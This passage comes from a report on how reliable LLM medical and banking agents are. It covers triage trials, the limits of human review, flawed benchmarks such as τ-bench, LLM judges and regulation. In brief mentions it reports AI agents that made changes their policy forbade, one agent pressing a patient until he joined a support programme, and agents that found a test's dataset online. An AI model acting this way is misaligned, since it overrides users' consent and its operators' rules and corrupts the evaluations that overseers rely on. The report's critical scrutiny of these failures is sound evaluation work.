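*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) measured whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

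Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults each played the patient in one or two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, for as many turns as they liked. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers, each stating a course of action and the conditions behind it. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

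| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of the three | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing a course of action and better at naming conditions. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that they named one a little under half the time. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

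The models were nearly perfect at naming conditions, but choosing the course of action matters more for a patient's safety. They averaged only 56% on that task, even when given the whole scenario, so people's mistakes explain only part of the poor results on it.

### Where the right answers got lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions. The models mentioned at least one in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. Participants named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of their final answers, so in at least a third of all cases the model mentioned one and the participant left it out. A model that asked better questions could recover the 26 percentage points lost during the conversation, but not the larger loss that occurred when participants left relevant conditions out of their answers.

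Participants had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models offered 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct, only slightly better than picking from those suggestions at random.

The researchers also read 30 transcripts. In 16 of them, the first message left out information the model needed, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any more symptoms. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. Another recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation. One participant trusted the advice because the AI "seemed pretty confident", but others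 steered the model away from a mistake despite having no medical training.

Two participants described the student's headache to a model in similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to rest in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the models. The statistics blog StatsChat (2026) points out that only one of the two participants had stressed how suddenly the headache began. That difference was medically important because a sudden start is a sign of bleeding around the brain. A doctor would have asked about it, and the second participant might have received the right advice if the model had done the same.

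The participants weren't ill, and they earned £2.25 each. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to type much. But the control group worked under the same conditions, so the comparison between groups is still fair.

### Simulated patients as a substitute

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with language models and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right course of action 57% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. They also varied far less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

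The simulations were also poor at predicting which scenarios real people would find hard. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real people did only 2 to 3 points better at choosing the course of action. The relationship could be weak partly because the simulated scores were extreme, whereas real success rates rarely reach 0% or 100%. That can't explain why the researchers found no relationship for naming conditions.

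Exam scores were no better at predicting how well people did with a model. The researchers picked 236 MedQA questions on the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario, but fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

Much of the research on agents, including τ-bench and its successors, relies on simulated users, who may not behave like real people. Shi and colleagues found that their simulated bank customers mostly follow their instructions, but this doesn't show that they behave like real customers, who may forget which card they lost or stop reading after the first line of a reply. Tests with simulated users can still reveal that an agent breaks a rule, but the agent's success rate is probably higher than it would be with the public. A simulator that forgot details and misread replies might be more realistic,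 although researchers would have to check it against real conversations.

### Newer models

The models tested in the Oxford study date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but leave open whether people would get better results with them.

A trial in China comes closest to a repeat. In *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, 6,360 laypeople first guess without help and then use either DeepSeek or a search engine. The researchers also compare them with the model alone and with doctors. The trial has finished, but no results seem to have appeared yet.

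Other recent studies test newer systems without real users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers collected 960 replies by varying details of each case. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the test resembled an exam, because it made the model choose one of four letters and prevented it from asking questions. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models with both exam-style prompts and messages written the way patients write. The objection is reasonable, but realistic wording changes only what the model receives, and in the Oxford study most of the loss occurred after the model had replied.

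Better design may help people get more out of a model. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (October 2026) reports a trial offered to 5,960 US adults in Google's health app. The trial compared a minimally instructed chatbot with two versions of an agent that guides patients step by step through preparing for an appointment. Clinicians rated the guided conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient and about equally safe. Users of the guided agent more often felt prepared, but they were surveyed right after the conversation, so their answers don't show whether the appointment went better. The trial also doesn't show how either kind of chatbot compares with using none.

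*Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, a Lahore University of Management Sciences trial that is still recruiting, tests an interface built to address both problems from the Oxford study, in which participants described their symptoms incompletely and misread the advice.

### Patients in a working clinic

Google's medical agent, AMIE, produced more encouraging results with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a primary care clinic in Boston from April to November 2025. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The agent took each patient's history, summarised it and asked the patient to correct the summary, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and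 a summary.

A physician watched every chat live over a video call and was required to stop it if the patient might come to harm, became very distressed or asked to end it. No physician had to stop a chat, though with 100 chats the true rate of stopped chats could still be as high as 3%. Physicians spoke up three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

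For the 98 patients who also saw a doctor, AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. The top three included it in 75%, and the first choice matched it in 56%. About half of the final diagnoses had no test to confirm them. Reviewers who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the doctors' as similar in quality, but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. Most of the doctors could have read AMIE's list before making their own diagnosis, so the two weren't fully independent.

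These results conflict less with the Oxford study than they appear to. Brodeur and colleagues measured whether AMIE listed the right diagnosis, while Bean and colleagues' main result was whether the participant did. In the closest comparison, AMIE's first three suggestions included the diagnosis in 75% of cases, and the model in the Oxford study mentioned a relevant condition in 69% of conversations, among an average of two suggestions. The gap is small, though the cases and the marking differ. A doctor examined the Boston patients after they used AMIE, whereas the Oxford participants had to decide alone.

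The clinic had also chosen patients for whom a chat was likely to go well. Staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy, mental health problems and people without a computer or tablet. Even so, in two chats that the researchers excluded, the patient wanted to discuss a different problem from the one the appointment was for, which a scripted patient never does.

### Alerts for clinicians in Kenya

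*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials in a working health service. It tested AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o, at 16 clinics run by Penda Health. The tool reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it detects a problem. It doesn't converse with patients. The researchers randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers, who treat patients without a doctor present, and compared results for 9,347 patients.

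Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes one success in which AI checked a clinician's work, rather than the usual arrangement of a person checking an agent's. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. After a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, she listened to his heart and heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

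An independent panel also judged that clinicians with the tool recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 102 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and 94 whose clinicians didn't (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports this as a 23% decrease in failures, although the raw number was higher with the tool. The adjustment is reasonable because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other, but the trial doesn't establish a benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

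An earlier study by Penda and OpenAI, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covered nearly 40,000 visits. Its main results were 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. Such errors are easier to study than treatment failures because they are much more common, but many may not affect the patient's recovery.

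| Study | Conversation over several turns? | Clinician's role |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Yes, with people playing patients | None during the chat |
| Google visit preparation | Yes, with app users | Rated conversations for the study |
| AMIE in Boston | Yes, with patients | Watched every chat, then another saw the patient |
| Penda Health | No, alerts based on notes | Made every decision |

None of these results supports letting patients use an agent without supervision. Only one of the four studies compared chatbot users with people who had no chatbot, and it found no benefit. In the two clinics, a professional made the decisions.

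The finance studies with real people described earlier concern investment advice, not customers like Dana, who needs the right card cancelled. To study such customers, a bank could use random assignment, as the Oxford study did, and send each caller to either the agent or staff. Satisfied customers may not notice a mistake, so the bank would have to check whether each customer got what they needed, for instance by counting reversed transactions and repeat calls.

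### Handing cases to a person

Staff can review an agent at several points. A physician can watch the agent live, as in Boston, but that takes as much of a doctor's time as a consultation. Staff can also approve each action before it takes effect. More often, institutions try to save time by letting the agent handle most cases and escalate the doubtful ones to staff.

Suppose a clinic's agent handles 1,000 requests for repeat prescriptions and gets 100 wrong. It hands over the 200 cases it is least sure about, and these contain 70 of the errors. Reviewers catch 80% of them, or 56. They miss 14, and another 30 never reach them, so 44 errors remain. In general,

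errors left = E × (1 − s × r),

where E is the number of errors, s is the share of them that the agent hands over, and r is the share of those that reviewers catch.

| | Errors among the 200 cases | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 70 | 80% | 44 |
| Confidence is a fair guide | 45 | 80% | 64 |
| Confidence is no guide | 20 | 80% | 84 |
| Reviewers tire | 70 | 50% | 65 |
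| Confidence is no guide and reviewers tire | 20 | 50% | 90 |

If confidence is no guide to errors, the 200 cases are in effect a random fifth of the total and contain a fifth of the errors. The row for a fair guide uses GPT-5.5's discrimination score of 0.72 from the airline test. If confidence in right and wrong cases follows two overlapping bell curves, a score of 0.72 means that about 45 of the errors are among the 200 least confident cases. For 70 errors to be among them, the score would have to be about 0.87, so the original example is optimistic.

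Even perfect reviewers would leave 30 errors in the original example, because the agent didn't hand those cases over. If the clinic had the agent hand over 400 cases containing 85 of the errors, the same catch rate would leave 32. But if the doubled workload lowered the catch rate to 60%, 49 errors would remain, more than in the original example. Reviewers can also introduce errors. If they wrongly changed 5% of the 130 correct cases among the original 200, they would add six or seven.

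*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) tested a different signal for escalation, disagreement between two small models about how urgent a patient's message was. Staff would review every message on which the models disagreed, which was 36% to 43% of messages, depending on the pair. When the models agreed, they were right only 56% to 60% of the time, so about a quarter of all messages would have received a wrong label that nobody checked. Stronger models would probably do better, but two models can agree because they make the same mistake.

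Confidence is also the wrong test for some cases. Mr. Okafor's agent could be very confident in a dose based on an old weight. The harness can require approval for actions that are dangerous or hard to undo, however confident the agent is. Some of χ-Bench's agents also rarely recognised that a request lacked evidence, so a hospital can't rely on an agent to ask for help when it should.

### Reviewers who miss errors

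Automation complacency is the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to stop checking it properly. If an agent is right 99 times out of 100, a reviewer who approves everything will be right just as often, and may not hear about the one error for months. Reviewers can therefore become less careful as the agent improves. Selecting doubtful cases for review helps because reviewers see errors more often. In the original example, errors make up 35% of the 200 selected cases but only 10% of the full 1,000.

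Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders and industry observers have begun to worry about such complacency. Their worry doesn't show how many errors bank staff miss.

Doctors do not always review the agent's work before they see the patient. In 16 of the 60 surveys completed in the Boston study (27%), doctors reported that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. They returned surveys for only 61% of visits, so the true share could be higher or lower. These doctors had agreed to take part in the study, and doctors in a busy hospital might miss the review more often.

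People who read an AI's answer may trust it too much. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) tested people who searched for general information with a chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, people who trusted it more were less likely to find the right answer. Those who thought they knew the topic also did worse, which suggests that reviewers' confidence in their own expertise isn't a reliable sign of how well they check. The participants were not professional reviewers, who may be more careful.

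In the Kenyan trial, the problem was instead that clinicians often didn't fully follow sound advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases (20%), partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those included all 195 in which the advice was fully followed, clinicians ignored some or all of it in the other 521. Njeri told Michigan Public that the tool's recommendations were helpful about half the time. Clinicians who see many unhelpful alerts may learn to dismiss the important ones.

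Telling staff to be more sceptical would therefore reduce one kind of mistake and could increase the other. Adding a person to a good system also doesn't automatically improve it. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone did better than both. In another, doctors with a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and the model alone again did best.

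### Making review work

With the first version of Penda's tool, clinicians had to ask for feedback, and they used the tool in only about 60% of visits. The later version checks every visit automatically and puts its advice on the screen, but the red alerts show that clinicians didn't always follow it.

A reviewer also needs to see the actual orders next to the agent's note, and preferably the recent weight next to the dose. A doctor who reads only a note stating that Mr. Okafor's aspirin order has ended will approve it, even if the order is still active. Software can make some of these comparisons without lapses from fatigue. No reviewer could guarantee the consistency of the identity-check block in the simulated bank, which worked every time.

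An institution can also measure both parts of the formula. It can estimate how many errors reviewers catch by planting known errors among their cases, then removing them before they affect anyone. If reviewers caught 40 of 50, the true catch rate would probably lie between 67% and 89%. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, though the studies described here didn't test that. To find errors the agent fails to hand over, staff can check a random sample of the cases it kept. In the original example, 800 such cases contain 30 errors, so a sample of 80 would contain three on average, enough to reveal a problem but too few for a precise estimate.

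### Protection or reassurance

People can supply information that an agent lacks. A doctor can examine the patient or phone the family, and with that advantage the doctors in Boston wrote more practical treatment plans. A bank employee can hear that someone in the room is pressuring a customer. Review also gives the patient or customer a person who can correct mistakes and is accountable for the decision. Even the imperfect reviewers in the original example more than halved the number of errors.

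The case against human review is that institutions may count it as a safeguard without knowing how many errors it catches. When a bank says staff check all uncertain cases, the process could leave 44 out of 100 errors uncorrected, or it could leave 90. If managers let the agent change prescriptions or make larger payments because staff will review its work, patients and customers could be worse off than with a more limited agent and no reviewer. The reviewer may then be blamed for missing an error after having only 30 seconds to find it.

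The evidence supports review when the reviewer has time, information that doesn't come from the agent, and the power to stop the action. The Boston supervisors had the time and the power, and they watched one chat at a time. An employee who approves hundreds of agent summaries a day is much less likely to notice a wrong one. Until a hospital or bank has measured what share of the agent's errors its reviewers catch, it should give the agent only the powers it would give an agent that no one reviewed.

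## How far a test score can be trusted

A hospital or bank that hasn't measured its own agent's errors has to judge the agent by published test scores. Those scores can be off by tens of points for reasons unrelated to the agent. Many of the measured cases come from τ-bench because researchers have examined it closely. Other tests may have just as many faults.

### Wrong answer keys

In one of τ-bench's airline tasks, a customer's flight is delayed, but the customer doesn't want to change or cancel the booking. The airline's policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, so the agent should pay nothing. But the answer key required a $150 certificate, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy.

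In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked every airline and shop task by hand and found this error. Some tasks had two correct outcomes, but the answer key accepted only one. In 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks, the simulated customer's instructions left out something the agent needed. One customer wanted to pay with "the credit card" but had two on file, and only one counted as correct. Cuadron and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable score was about 70% for the airline tasks and 92% for the shop tasks.

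They then corrected the tasks and reran three models on the airline test.

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first on the corrected tasks. The original scores were close enough that chance could explain their order, so a bank could not have used them to tell which model was best. The corrected tasks also give fuller instructions, which may have made them easier as well as fairer.

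The best accuracy on Princeton's website is 58.8% on all 50 airline tasks and 83.1% on the 26 left after Rabanser and colleagues excluded 24 faulty ones. Calibration improved too, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, so faulty answer keys don't explain why agents give different results from one run to the next.

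Ambiguous tasks lower pass^k more than they lower the single-run pass rate. An agent that picks one of the two credit cards at random passes half the time but passes five times in a row only 3% of the time. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the records of airline runs and concluded that pass^5 was understated by nearly 50% because of errors and ambiguities in the tasks.

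Faults in a test can also raise scores. When the correct outcome is to change nothing, an end-state check passes an agent that does nothing. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), such an agent passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its shop tasks on every run. GPT-4o, the best model in the original τ-bench paper, scored 35% on the airline tasks. It could do things that an idle agent can't, but readers can't infer that from its airline score alone.

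Repairs have been only partly successful. τ³-bench revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, but *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that it left the airline's ambiguous policy unchanged. Two revised tasks now have opposite answers under the same clause, one allowing a workaround and the other refusing it. A bank that writes its own test will run into the same problem wherever its rules are unclear, and it will have to decide what a rule means before it can write the answer.

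### Runs left out of the average

In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) adapted the airline, shop and telecom tests for Japanese and found that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks were still invalid. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on six airline tasks they repaired rose from 27.8% to 77.8%, although the language also changed.

They also found a fault in how the software calculates scores. It treated an empty reply or a badly formed tool call from an agent as a technical problem, retried the run up to three times, and left it out of the average if the problem persisted. On the airline tasks, 75 of the small model Qwen3.5-4B's 150 runs ended in empty replies. Its reported score was still 93.3%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 85.3%, and must come from 70 successes in the other 75 runs.

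Counting the missing runs as failures would have given the model a score of 47%. When Yano and colleagues counted every such error as a failure, it scored only 28.7%. The score probably fell further because the model no longer had the extra chances that retries had given it. Scores for the strongest models changed much less. A bank reading any test report should check how many runs the testers started as well as how many they scored, because a run that leaves a customer without a reply is also a failure.

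### Leaked questions

A high score means little if the agent has already seen the answers. On 8 December 2025, Princeton removed a group of results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the worked examples that the harness gave the agent to imitate included some from the test itself.

Test questions can also leak into a model's training data, or an agent can find them while it works. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents with web access found the test's dataset online. A reader could notice the search in the record of such a run, but not from a pass-or-fail score.

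One defence is a private test, whose tasks the organisers never publish. Artificial Analysis (2026) added τ-Banking to its Intelligence Index, an average of several tests, in June 2026. In September it replaced τ-Banking with AutomationBench-AA, a private set of 657 tasks in areas such as finance, human resources and customer support. The company said it changed the index to get closer to real work, make gaming harder and reduce saturation, which happens when most models score near the top. It didn't report a leak from τ-Banking, and that test wasn't close to saturation, since the best score was still 51.3% in December.

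Earlier in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had doubled the weight of private tests in the index to 40%, and the new test raised it to 45%.

AutomationBench-AA also scores rule violations more strictly. An agent earns the share of a task's objectives that it completes, but it gets zero for the task if it breaks any guardrail, meaning something it must leave intact. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% but completed every objective without a violation in only 41.6% of tasks. Artificial Analysis runs each task once, so the results don't measure consistency.

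Outsiders can't check the answer keys of a private test. Cuadron and colleagues found τ-bench's errors because the tasks were public. A private test with as many errors could mislead its users for years unless the organisers had someone independent review it. A hospital or bank can partly avoid this problem by writing a private test from its own past cases, which its staff can check and developers have never seen.

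### Judges that miss faults

When a program can't grade an answer, testers often use an LLM judge, which also needs testing. They usually have a person grade some of the same answers and count how often the person and the judge agree.

In *χ-Bench*, the test of insurance and care management work, Chen, Metelski and colleagues compared the decisions of the judge, Claude Opus 4.7, with those of an independent healthcare worker on nine runs by Claude Opus 4.6. The judge and the healthcare worker agreed on 66 of 69 decisions, or 96%. But if nearly all the work is good, two graders can agree most of the time by passing almost everything without looking closely.

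Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader passes the work. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. In this case pₑ is about 85%, so κ is (0.957 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852), or about 0.71. Researchers usually call that substantial agreement.

The published figures are consistent only if one grader marked seven decisions as failures and the other marked four of the same seven. The stricter grader was almost certainly the healthcare worker, who also failed three whole runs while Claude failed two. Claude would then have missed three of the seven faults. Seven faults are too few for a reliable estimate, but they matter more to a hospital than the 62 decisions that both graders passed. A hospital that checks its own AI judge should therefore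 include plenty of failed work in the sample.

Chen, Metelski and colleagues also had a second judge, GLM-5.2, grade all the runs of three agents.

| Agent's model | Score with Claude as judge | Score with GLM-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.0% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 18.7% | 16.4% |

Changing the judge reduced Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 from seven points to one. Claude may have favoured a model from its own family, a known bias in LLM judges. This isn't conclusive, because GLM-5.2 also lowered the score of GLM-5.1, a model from its own family. To limit such bias, Artificial Analysis divides the grading in one of its tests among judges from three developers.

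An LLM judge can also be consistent but wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) collected 2,160 airline and shop conversations and had an LLM judge grade each one twice. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the end-state check in only 56.2% of conversations.

Two people also labelled 120 of the conversations. In 11 of these, the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that didn't qualify. The judge passed at least ten of the 11, even when it was given the policy. A stronger judge passed six without the policy. With the policy, it failed all 11, but it also failed most of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly. A polite, fluent conversation seems to be poor evidence that the agent's actions were allowed.

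A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one. But it used the answer key to determine whether a change was needed, and a live service has no such key. The program would also accept a refund of the wrong amount. Still, the result suggests that a bank should use software to check whatever a rule can settle, and an LLM judge for the rest.

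### Correct results reached the wrong way

An end-state check, by contrast, detects a forbidden cancellation but misses policy violations that still lead to a correct result. Im cites a study of the airline test in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data violated the policy, even though the database ended up correct.

*All Required, In Order* (Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a call about a patient's insurance, where the order of the steps matters. The agent correctly states that the patient pays $25 per visit, and only then starts to confirm the patient's identity. Each reply may look good on its own, but the agent has disclosed private information too early and cannot undo that later.

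They propose dividing a conversation into phases, such as confirming identity, obtaining consent and explaining coverage. For each phase, the evaluator records when it started, when it finished and whether the agent completed it properly. A conversation passes if the agent completed every required phase and, for each pair in which phase i has to come before phase j,

eᵢ < sⱼ,

where eᵢ is the turn at which phase i finished and sⱼ is the turn at which phase j started. If an agent explains coverage in turn 2 and finishes confirming identity in turn 5, it has completed both phases, but 5 is not less than 2, so the conversation fails. The record also shows a reviewer which turns to read.

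The comparison of turn numbers is reliable, but someone still has to decide whether the agent completed each phase, and if an LLM judge does this, its errors carry over into the result. Kulkarni and colleagues demonstrate the method in two case studies, on taking a respiratory history and checking insurance benefits, which is too little evidence to tell how often it would be wrong. An agent can also follow the right order and still behave improperly. For example, the agent that pressed the patient Mr. Desai until he joined a support programme did get his consent before enrolling him.

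### What a clean record proves

Even if a bank has corrected the answer key, kept the test private and checked the judge, an agent that passes every task may still have a failure rate too high for the bank to accept.

If an agent fails in a share p of conversations, its chance of getting through n independent conversations without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

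(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

This is the rule of three. An agent with a higher failure rate would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the bank can rule out such a rate with 95% confidence.

| Independent runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be |
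|---|---|
| 26 (the airline test without its faulty tasks) | 11% |
| 97 (τ-Banking) | 3% |
| 657 (AutomationBench-AA) | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

An agent that passed all 97 τ-Banking tasks could still fail 300 times a day at a bank that handles 10,000 requests a day. The last row corresponds to SIL 4, a safety standard cited by Rabanser and colleagues that requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. People could not review enough test conversations to show a rate that low, so most of the evidence would have to come from safeguards in the harness that engineers can test separately.

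An agent that meets the bank's target can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the target of 1 in 1,000, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 conversations without a failure. The bank could allow one failure, but it would then need about 4,700 conversations to show with the same confidence that the agent meets the target.

Repeating the same tasks does not increase the range of situations a test covers. Running the 97 banking tasks 31 times each gives just over 3,000 runs, but the test still contains only 97 situations. If the agent always fails with joint accounts and no task includes one, more repeats won't reveal the problem.

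Statisticians estimate how many independent runs a set of repeats is worth with the formula

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per task, and ρ measures how alike the results for a single task are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always identical). Claude Opus 5.5's results on τ-Banking, with four runs of each task, imply a ρ of about two-thirds. Its 388 runs were therefore worth about 130 independent ones for estimating its average score. Even with unlimited repeats, the figure would never exceed about 145. Repeats are still the right way to measure consistency, but only new tasks can show how an agent handles new situations. Tasks written from one template are partly repeats as well.

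The same limit affects rankings. In Artificial Analysis' τ-Banking results on 1 December, the top three models were less than one point apart. With 97 tasks, each score has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. Comparing models on identical tasks is somewhat more precise than that margin suggests, but not precise enough to tell which of the three is best.

### When an old result stops applying

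A test result describes one version of an agent, with a particular model, harness and set of instructions. A hospital may change any of these within weeks.

The harness affects scores, as *χ-Bench* showed, and its effect can be larger than the model's. The table compares scores from Princeton's airline leaderboard in two harnesses, one built for calling tools and one for general use. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) identifies which scores came from the general-use harness.

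| Model | Tool-calling harness | General harness |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (high reasoning) | 56% | 18% |
| o3 | 54% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 44% | 18% |

In the tool-calling harness, o4-mini scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.1, but it scored 36 points lower in the general one. Each score comes from a single run of all 50 tasks, including the faulty ones, so small differences mean little, but o4-mini's drop from 56% to 18% between the two harnesses is far too large to be chance.

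Smaller changes can also affect scores. In *χ-Bench*, GPT-5.5's success rate in reviewing insurance requests fell from 32.0% to 25.3% when the researchers gave it the same tools in the form of typed commands, though with 25 cases this could be chance. A change of language can have a much larger effect. On 80 shop tasks that Yano and colleagues translated without other repairs, Kimi-K3 scored 84.2% in English and 47.5% in Japanese. One likely reason is an instruction about output format, which made the model send customers code instead of sentences more often in Japanese. GPT-5.6 Sol's score hardly changed.

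New safeguards also need testing. Im gave agents three safeguards, including a check of the evidence before every database change, but these did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. The software that summarised the evidence for these checks left out details such as the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity, so the checks rejected valid requests. The identity-check block in the simulated bank worked better, perhaps because it looked for a logged identity check instead of relying on a summary.

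A model's score can also change because the test changed. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a new version of τ-Banking that fixed the scoring of runs in which the agent recovered from a problem, and replaced the LLM judges in three other tests. Most models' overall scores moved by less than a point, but one model's score rose by 2.7 points without any change to the model. "τ-bench airline" can now mean the original 50 tasks, a corrected set, the 26 clean tasks or the τ³ revision, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the version.

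A provider may also update a model without changing its name. None of the studies described here measured the effect of such an update. Some providers offer dated versions, such as the claude-sonnet-4-20250514 that Cuadron and colleagues tested. An institution that uses one can at least choose when to switch.

Software engineers check each update with regression testing, which means rerunning a fixed set of cases to see whether anything that used to work has broken. With agents, a single new failure may be chance, so the bank has to compare how many cases changed in each direction. Suppose it runs the same 200 cases before and after an update, and 12 that used to pass now fail, while 2 that used to fail now pass. If the update had made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The bank should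 hold back the update and read the 12 conversations that now fail.

Anyone relying on a test score should read the individual failures even if the average stays the same. In the simulated bank, the skill files caused almost as many failures as they fixed, so the overall score hardly changed. If some of the new failures had been payments to the wrong person, the average would not have shown it.

A bank that runs a 200-case regression test after a model update would probably miss a new fault that affects one conversation in 1,000. The 3,000 conversations without a failure that it collected before the update only apply to the old version, so it has to start counting again. If the model changes every few months, the bank may never collect enough conversations with any one version to show such a low failure rate.

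## What regulators ask for and what tests can show

Few regulators ask for proof of a very low failure rate, so a bank that can't collect enough conversations to provide it may not have to. As of December 2026, regulators in the United States, Britain, Singapore and the European Union expect institutions to control the risks of their AI systems, but their main rules set no maximum failure rate for agents. The most specific numbers come from Utah, which lets AI renew some prescriptions and issue new ones for acne.

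### US banks and brokers

From 2011, US supervisors had a standard guide to checking banks' models, such as formulas for credit risk. Under this guidance, SR 11-7, they expected someone independent of the developers to validate each model, and the bank to compare its predictions with what later happened. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced it with the version announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

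The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because, according to the OCC, they are "novel and rapidly evolving". An agent that reads a borrower's score and explains it to a customer is therefore out of scope, even though the formula that produced the score is covered. Even for the models it covers, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank for not following it. A vendor's blog post, Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, quotes the sentence after the exclusion, which leaves controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover to a bank's own risk management. In July, the agencies were still planning to ask the public for information about the excluded systems, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

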